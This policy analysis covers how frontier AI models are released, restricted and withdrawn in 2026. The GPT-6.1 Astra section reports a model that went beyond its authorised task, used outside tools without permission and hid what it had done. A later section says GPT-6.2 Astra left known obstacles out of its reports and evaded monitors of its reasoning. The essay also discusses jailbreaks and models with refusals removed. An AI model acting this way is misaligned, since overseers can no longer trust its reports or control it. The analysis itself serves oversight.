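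The company then based its case for release on the claim that models that were comparable or stronger in these areas were "already downloadable". An attacker who could not get Inkling could use one of those models, and defenders already had to cope with them. The company also considered whether Inkling might make existing abilities easier to use, because it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. It concluded that Inkling would not meaningfully do so.

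This is a reasonable judgement of marginal risk, provided that the company compared its altered models with rival models whose refusals had also been removed. The argument no longer holds once a developer's models match the strongest open models. Thinking Machines accepts this and expects its approach to change as its models improve. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

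For stronger models, Thinking Machines suggests a stage between hosted access and open weights. Users would fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, using their own data and training methods, without holding the weights. The developer could watch for misuse and cut people off. The company argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness at a lower risk. It has an interest in the idea because it runs such a service, Tinker, but the reasoning holds for other developers too. The approach would mainly fail people who need to run a model on their own machines, such as a security team handling confidential files.

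Inkling's marginal risk became even smaller within two months, when the release of GLM-5.3 gave attackers a better downloadable model for hacking.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai had more reason to hesitate than Thinking Machines. Z.ai knew before release that GLM-5.3 could solve more than three times as many exploit-writing tasks as its predecessor, and it admitted that this ability had grown faster than it expected. It also could not argue that models equally capable of hacking were already available for download.

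Z.ai published these results when it announced the model on 14 August, but held back the weights for two weeks to run more tests and strengthen the safeguards. It released them on 28 August under a more restrictive licence than before.

Two weeks is enough for many useful tests, since a full run of ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 takes about three days. It is also enough to train a model to refuse more requests. But anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training, and GLM-5.3's refusals were still weak when outsiders tested them.

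The delay was probably too short to remove the ability itself. Filtering the original training data would have meant building a new base model. But all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base, so Z.ai could have gone back to an earlier stage, at lower cost, and left out the practice in writing exploits, much as Moonshot later said it had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

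Two weeks could also have given defenders time to patch. Z.ai launched its service for scanning software when it announced the model, so software owners could start looking for flaws before the weights were out. How much that helps depends on how fast people install patches. Suppose an owner issues a patch on the first day, and the share of machines without it halves every 30 days. After *d* days the share still exposed is

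2^(−*d*/30)

| Period | Days | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's announcement to the release of its weights | 14 | 72% |
| Mythos Preview's announcement to the launch of Fable 5 | 63 | 23% |
| Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights | 143 | 4% |

The halving time is invented, and real patching is less regular. Browsers update themselves within days, while some factory and hospital equipment goes unpatched for years. The figures also apply only to flaws that someone finds on the first day. Still, most machines that don't update automatically would remain exposed to a flaw after two weeks of warning. Z.ai did nothing to provide the nearly five months between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which helped defenders much more than the two weeks.

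The licence could do even less against attackers, because a criminal who downloads the weights would probably ignore it. It may influence businesses that build the model into products or host it for others, because it can give a developer a legal claim against a company that breaks its terms.

The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had said publicly beforehand which test result would make it keep the weights private. CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September, too late for any finding to change the decision.

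### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, whereas concern about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been mainly about capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had decided on a limited release of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High.

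In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acted more as its developers intended, and as better at staying within what people had authorised it to do.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its original task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to hide what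 it had or hadn't done and used outside tools and services without asking permission.

Each fault makes the other worse. If an agent oversteps its task but reports doing so, a person can usually correct it, and a misleading report about a harmless job may do little damage. An agent that does something nobody asked for and then conceals it is much harder to catch, particularly if it works for hours without supervision. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement at long, unsupervised work.

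OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. It had planned an October launch and could have announced it at its developer conference the next day, so the decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar notes that the company could still launch the model later. Jain's judgement, quoted in press accounts, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but outsiders can't tell how narrow without the scores and the level OpenAI required. California's disclosure law requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, so it doesn't require one here.

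The case also shows a limit of staged release. Giving a hacking tool to trusted defenders first reduces the main risk, which is misuse by other people, but a model that exceeds its instructions also endangers trusted users and the developer's own staff. Declining to release a model therefore does not remove the risk from internal use. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and in products. Fortune reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

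Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. One cautious choice does not answer this objection, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to tell the public, and it could lower the standard next time if a competitor were about to overtake it. To do the job better, an outside body would need access to the same tests and time to run some of its own.

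### How GPT-6.2 Astra differed

On 26 October OpenAI published a system card addendum for another, similarly named model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November with a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the highlights of the system card. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first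 model OpenAI released that reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

These highlights compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had dropped. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope, so if GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra there, it improved on GPT-6.1. The evidence on honest reporting is less reassuring. GPT-6.2 was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at leaving out known obstacles, a fault closely related to one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the remaining fault as minor, but nobody else can check unless it publishes GPT-6.1's results.

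Mowshowitz goes further and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests are likely to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows. The concern about misleading tests is well founded, since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can keep the same score while its behaviour in ordinary use gets worse. It is unknown whether this happened with GPT-6.2.

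GPT-6.2 Astra's release is also a rare documented case of an outside tester getting a developer to change a model before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with OpenAI's biological filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every such request. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release.

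Ordinary users would not have got this help from the early version either, because every version refused throughout when the full safeguards were on. OpenAI's fix restored a second layer of protection in case the filters failed. At Anthropic, contractor conversations went unfiltered for eleven months, which suggests that this second layer is worth having.

### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

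Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected serious harm if such a model spread. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, questioned this in the autumn of 2026. In a post from a few weeks before the surge of disclosures in October, which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models &amp; cyber risks?*, quotes at length, the argument went as follows:

- Many people treated Mythos in April as a new kind of weapon that would destabilise society in the wrong hands.
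- GLM-5.3 has since reached the same level of ability, and anyone can download it.
- More than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed.
- So if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, cyberattacks would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

Lambert expected existing trends to accelerate but did not expect a sudden jump in risk. Lambert also pointed out that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

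Some critics replied that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert looked for examples and found some strong language from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert considered more reasonable. "Severe" could describe a very expensive year for software companies, so a year without a collapse would refute Wiblin's statement but not Anthropic's.

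A bigger problem with the original argument is that it uses GLM-5.3 in late August to judge what Mythos would have done in April. By August, defenders had had 143 days to prepare and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The restriction that the argument treats as unnecessary may therefore explain some of the calm after GLM-5.3's release. An attacker with Mythos in April would have had those flaws to choose from, and few defenders would have had a comparable tool.

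A quiet month is also weak evidence. A pessimist might think an open model of this strength has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster in any given month. That still leaves an 80% chance of a quiet first month, so a quiet month barely counts against the pessimist's view. Attackers may also need weeks to turn an exploit into a working operation, and some victims don't notice a break-in for months.

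Still, the restriction can't account for all of the calm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, even if they clicked on nothing. So even after months of extra work by defenders, GLM-5.3 could build a serious attack on a popular browser. Lambert points out that an attacker would also have to get people to visit the site, and that an exploit is only one step of many. If the world remained stable while anyone with the weights could build attacks like this, the most alarming predictions about April were probably too strong.

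### The disclosures of October 2026

In October software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". These included PHP2Shell and others affecting GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build software. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. News of a major security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, came at the end of the month.

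Lambert responded on 30 October, largely standing by the earlier argument but admitting to being nervous about it. The main change was to qualify the word "fine". Lambert now expects the industry to have to change how it works with software, at considerable expense, and thinks the earlier post should have given more credit to the safety researchers who had calmly predicted a period of instability. People who expected such a period might still call the result fine, but for everyone else the word understates the disruption.

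Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing. This is a more useful test than asking whether things are "fine", because outsiders can observe it. By Lambert's account, the trouble up to the end of October was mostly confined to organisations that run large digital products. That account fits the revised view better than it fits the original post or the talk of disaster, but it covers only the first two months after GLM-5.3's release and only the harm people had noticed by then.

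### What can be attributed to open weights

A disclosure, unlike an attack, often means that a defender found a flaw and the software's maker repaired it, so a rise in disclosures can be a sign that defenders are succeeding. Disclosure also creates a short-term danger, because attackers can look for the published flaw on machines that nobody has patched yet. The October figures combine both effects.

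The dates don't identify the models responsible either. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within about a week. Fable 5 had been public since June, and Glasswing's partners had been searching for flaws since April. Researchers commonly give a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing the flaw publicly. Someone who disclosed a flaw in mid-October may have found it in mid-July, before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

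To say how much harm open weights caused, an analyst would need to compare the attacks that happened with the attacks that would have happened without them:

share due to open weights = (attacks with open weights − attacks without) ÷ attacks with open weights

If serious attacks rise from 100 a month to 160 after a release, the share due to open weights depends on how many attacks would have happened without it. If attacks would have stayed at 100, open weights account for 60 of the 160, or about 38%. If hosted models and newly published flaws would have pushed the number to 150 anyway, open weights account for only 10, or about 6%. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the release, the second number in the formula, and the October disclosures do little to help estimate it.

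The role of open weights is clearer in some individual events. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so open weights did not cause one of the best-known AI break-ins of the year. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model to investigate, a benefit attributable to open weights. Epoch AI's Firefox attack shows what someone can do with GLM-5.3, but it was research and had no victims. Lambert does not attribute the Binance incident to any model, and warns that the cryptocurrency industry is a poor indicator of new harm because of its long history of thefts.

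Misuse of open weights is also harder to confirm than misuse of a hosted model. The developer of a hosted model may find the misuse in its conversation records and publish what it learns, but Z.ai has no record of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own computers. Investigators would have to find the model on a seized machine or recognise its work in the attacker's code, and code from one model can look much like code from another. A list of confirmed cases will therefore tend to undercount attacks that used open weights, and the lack of a confirmed case after two months is weak evidence of how many there were.

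## Who can withdraw a released model, and on what grounds

Developers, hosting sites and governments can each cut off some access to a model. In June 2026 the US government forced two hosted models offline, one of them for 19 days, under powers that nobody had used this way before. The clearest reason to withdraw a model would be proof that someone had used it to do serious harm. Such proof is hard to get, especially for open weights, so anyone who withdraws a model will usually have to act on weaker evidence, such as a new test result or a newly found way around the safeguards.

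### What developers promise

A developer can shut down a hosted model at any time, and may also promise to do so in stated circumstances. Anthropic made such a promise in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model already in use needed stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first try quick substitutes, such as blocking answers on some subjects. If those were not enough, it would take the model down and offer a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. A new test result could trigger this even if nobody had misused the model. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since.

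Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in 2025, promise to take measures, up to withdrawing and recalling a released model, if its risk stops being acceptable. They must tell the AI Office beforehand what could make the risk unacceptable. This is close to setting a trigger for those measures in advance, but the company chooses the conditions and the public usually can't read them. If the model's weights are open, the company can stop supplying them but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

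Anthropic has made a more specific proposal for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggests scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. In that case, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Those could include switching the model off, but Anthropic does not commit to that, even though most people would want the model offline until it was fixed.

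The measures in DeepSeek's policy, such as pausing a release, apply to models the company has not yet released. As the Chinese press described them, they include no remedy if DeepSeek discovers a danger in weights it has already published.

### Whether a licence can be revoked

A developer publishes weights under a licence that sets out what people may do with them. If the developer could cancel the licence, using existing copies might become unlawful, and law-abiding companies would then probably stop.

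Many developers use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under it on 13 June 2026, according to Lawfare. The licence has no expiry date, no clause for revoking it and no statement that it is irrevocable. Lawyers disagree about whether an owner could revoke it for people who already have copies, and those people could object that they had relied on the permission. The owner can choose different terms for its next model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, people may not need a licence to keep using them.

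Stricter licences typically let the owner end a user's rights if that user breaks the rules. If Meta ends a user's rights under its Llama licence, the user must stop using the model and delete it. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' legal terms and summarises them automatically, a DeepSeek licence grants perpetual, irrevocable rights but reserves a right to restrict access for violations, even remotely. DeepSeek could do that to a customer of its online service, but it has no remote connection to weights on someone else's computer. Clauses like these would not apply if a model turned out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, because that is not a violation by the user.

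### Hugging Face and the altered copies of GLM-5.3

A download site can remove weights without the developer's consent, including altered versions that the original developer may never have approved. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled with terms such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their refusals. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

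In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator, known as Audnai, had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November the site still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai to users who accepted certain conditions. Audnai claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version, from different creators, also stayed up, although they describe it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and say they have tested it writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one model explicitly branded for attacks.

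The policy's wording may partly explain this. A rule about what a model is designed for depends on the creator's purpose, and the easiest evidence of that is the creator's advertising. Audnai could comply, or appear to, by dropping three words from a model's name. But the wording doesn't explain why the third version stayed up. A rule about what a model can do would be harder to evade, but it would also apply to the original GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face would have to test models instead of reading their descriptions.

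People who work on these models disagree about whether the site should host them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that the result is only a machine that answers questions. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove the refusals themselves but worries about making ready-altered models available to everyone. Woodward's point is more useful to a hosting site. Taking down an altered copy hinders people who can download a model but can't retrain one, though it does little to stop skilled attackers. It also inconveniences defenders whose work a model's refusals would block.

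### What the EU can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had legal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop the models and put them on the market. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and that the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

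Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the provider to meet its basic obligations under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission demand that a model leave the market without that finding, even though this is the harsher measure. EU courts would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal as for risk reduction, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, but the Act does not specify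 how much.

SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* prints two definitions alongside the text that determine how far the power reaches. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or security, so the Commission can act before an attack. Making a model available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free, so a company can't avoid the law by giving its weights away. Someone like Audnai, who uploads an altered copy, may fall outside the law if the upload is not part of a business.

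It is less clear what recalling an open-weight model would mean, since a provider can't take back or disable weights on other people's computers. An order under Article 93 could stop the provider from supplying more copies in the EU and might also require it to warn known users.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. The Act gives providers a right to know the grounds for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond, and they can challenge the result in the EU's courts. But Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a dialogue about a dangerous model could continue while people download it.

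### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official gave a slightly different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the administration acted after it tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

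At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In the letter, he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

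Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company thought the order was a misunderstanding.

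More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

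The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government more early access to leading models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard.

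### Did the evidence justify the order?

Anthropic's main objection was that the reported jailbreak added no marginal risk, because attackers could already do the same things with other models. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same demonstration exploit. Several less capable models could also find the same vulnerabilities.

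The government could reply that the exploit mattered mainly as evidence that the safeguards had a gap and might have others. Fable 5 had the abilities of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use, so the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards working.

A jailbreak is stronger evidence of weak safeguards if testers rarely find that kind in well-protected models. Suppose testers find a narrow jailbreak in 90% of models with strong safeguards and 100% of models with weak ones. Finding one multiplies the odds that a model's safeguards are weak by only about 1.1. Suppose they also find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, in 2% of models with strong safeguards and 40% of those with weak ones. Finding one of these multiplies the odds by 20. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry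 is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of testing. Finding a narrow jailbreak was therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for withdrawing the model from hundreds of millions of people.

Briefly suspending a hosted model can still be sensible when the evidence is weak, because the developer can switch it back on. But the order was broader than the reported problem. The jailbreak concerned the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and Mythos 5's vetted users already had access to most of what those safeguards restricted. Disabling Mythos 5 deprived defenders of a tool for two weeks and did little to prevent misuse by the public.

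It is also unclear who assessed the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done that analysis. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have seen something in June that later changed its view, but the government has not published an assessment that would show whether it did.

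### A legal basis made for exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

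Neither ground fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Both grounds apply to exports, but Anthropic's weights never left its control, and users abroad had only remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau had advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

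Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the best argument for the government unconvincing. The argument is that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. But export rules for software already treat a finished program differently from its source code, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. If giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export despite that possibility, then letting them chat with a model probably should not count as one merely because distillation is possible.

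On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Such cases are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge US agencies in court.

The episode also gives developers a reason to cooperate with the government that has little to do with how dangerous their models are. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part.

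### Export controls and public weights

The day after the United States cut off Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic ran the servers and had to obey US law, but a similar letter could not have stopped Z.ai.

Export law suits weights better than access to a hosted model, since someone who receives weights receives the technology itself. But the law largely stops applying once the weights are public. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already published. Part of the reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can practically contain weights after publication. The government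 never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The remaining option is to control the companies and what they need to build their next model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in countries of concern. The rule may slow the training of a successor to GLM-5.3, but it does not affect GLM-5.3 itself.

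The US government could also put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which would require a licence to send it US goods or technology. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. By mid-October it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for allegedly distilling American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Uren also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Those restrictions could matter more, because China's government can order Z.ai or DeepSeek not to release a model's weights in the first place.

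A US rule against publishing weights would also face constitutional objections. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that some people consider publishing weights protected speech, and that the risks would persist if other countries did not adopt similar limits. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. When US officials license speech, courts have generally required them to decide quickly and to allow a prompt appeal. These two requirements would improve a withdrawal rule even if weights are not speech.

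### What a workable trigger would need

Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether other public models have the same abilities, what would make the department lift the restriction, who decides, and by when. Before releasing a model, a developer should be able to find out what kind of evidence counts, how strong it must be, who decides, how long they have, and where the developer can appeal.

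| Who can act | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic's four criteria for jailbreaks, and the conditions that signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office | A public level of danger at which the developer will withdraw the model, and a decision-maker outside the company |
| Licence owners | Termination for breaking the terms, in some licences | Any ground based on how dangerous the model is |
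| Hugging Face | A ban on models designed for attacks | A clear standard for showing what a model was designed for |
| European Commission | A power to test, a named decision-maker, a right to respond and review by courts | A stated standard of proof for withdrawal, and a deadline for the decision |
| US Commerce Department | A named decision-maker who can act within hours | Published evidence, a standard of proof, a deadline for review and a reliable appeal |

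The EU has the most complete system and the United States has the fastest. A government could combine the two by separating a short suspension from a longer withdrawal. It might suspend a hosted model for 14 days if two independent testers had reproduced a jailbreak that let the model do something no freely available model could. Within those 14 days, it would have to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, or restore access. An extension would need stronger evidence, and the developer could challenge it in a court that can see the secret material. Under this rule, Amazon's report would not have justified a suspension if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

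The standard of proof should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose withdrawing a dangerous model would prevent harm *H*, and withdrawing a harmless one would cost its users *C*. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, withdrawal is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If the harm prevented by withdrawing a dangerous model (*H*) is 19 times the loss from withdrawing a safe one (*C*), a 5% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify withdrawal. Halting downloads of an open-weight model prevents only part of the harm, because existing copies remain. If it prevents a fifth, *H* falls to 3.8 times *C*, and the required chance rises to about 21%. A regulator would then need stronger evidence to withdraw an open-weight model than to suspend an equally dangerous hosted one, even though misuse of open weights is harder to detect.

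## What withdrawal does to weights that have been downloaded

Halting downloads achieves less the further the weights have already spread, and the weights of a popular model spread quickly. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. Far fewer people than that have a copy, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, but nobody knows how many. If OpenAI found a serious fault in the model, it could do little about those copies. By contrast, when an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI simply restored the previous version.

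### Where the copies go

Most copies of open models come from Hugging Face, so removing weights there stops more people from downloading them than removing them anywhere else. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the site holds about three million open models, that more than 200,000 companies rely on it, and that Nvidia is buying it for $12.9 billion.

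Other people then make new versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the site, describes a growing group of developers who compress and adapt other companies' models. Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 at four bits, so the compressed version runs on much cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. Compression also changes the files, so a site that searches for exact copies of the withdrawn files won't find the compressed versions.

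After a model's weights are released, versions that don't refuse requests soon appear. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of them in July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and that by 11 November the creator Audnai was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. Removing refusals takes little work because a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses, as Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024.

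Some companies run altered models for customers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, describes Abliteration.ai, a subscription service that offers open-weight models with their refusals removed. Its customers don't need the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. But such a company is much easier to shut down than thousands of private copies, because it has a name, servers and paying customers.

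Weights are hardest to withdraw from file-sharing networks. With BitTorrent, people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central store to close. NTIA's *AI Model Weights* notes that the French company Mistral released its own Mixtral 8x7B model this way. A link is useless once nobody shares the file, so Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* exaggerates when it advertises links to models that "can never be taken down".

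LibreAGI, a members-only archive, tries to prevent this by rewarding people for sharing rare models. A member who shares the only live copy of a model earns credit at four times the basic rate. 박정환 (2026), in *LibreAGI*, counted 33 entries in its public catalogue on 30 November 2026, totalling about 936 gigabytes. In 23 of them, someone had removed the refusals. The original pages were all still up on Hugging Face the next day, so members were preparing for removals that had not happened. The catalogue also holds enough information for someone else to rebuild the sharing network if the archive closes.

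| Where the copy is | What a removal order could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's page on Hugging Face | Further downloads from that page | Everyone who already has the files |
| Other people's uploads | Copies that the site can recognise | Changed files under uninformative names, and sites in other countries |
| A cloud service that offers the model | The service | Customers who load their own copy onto rented machines |
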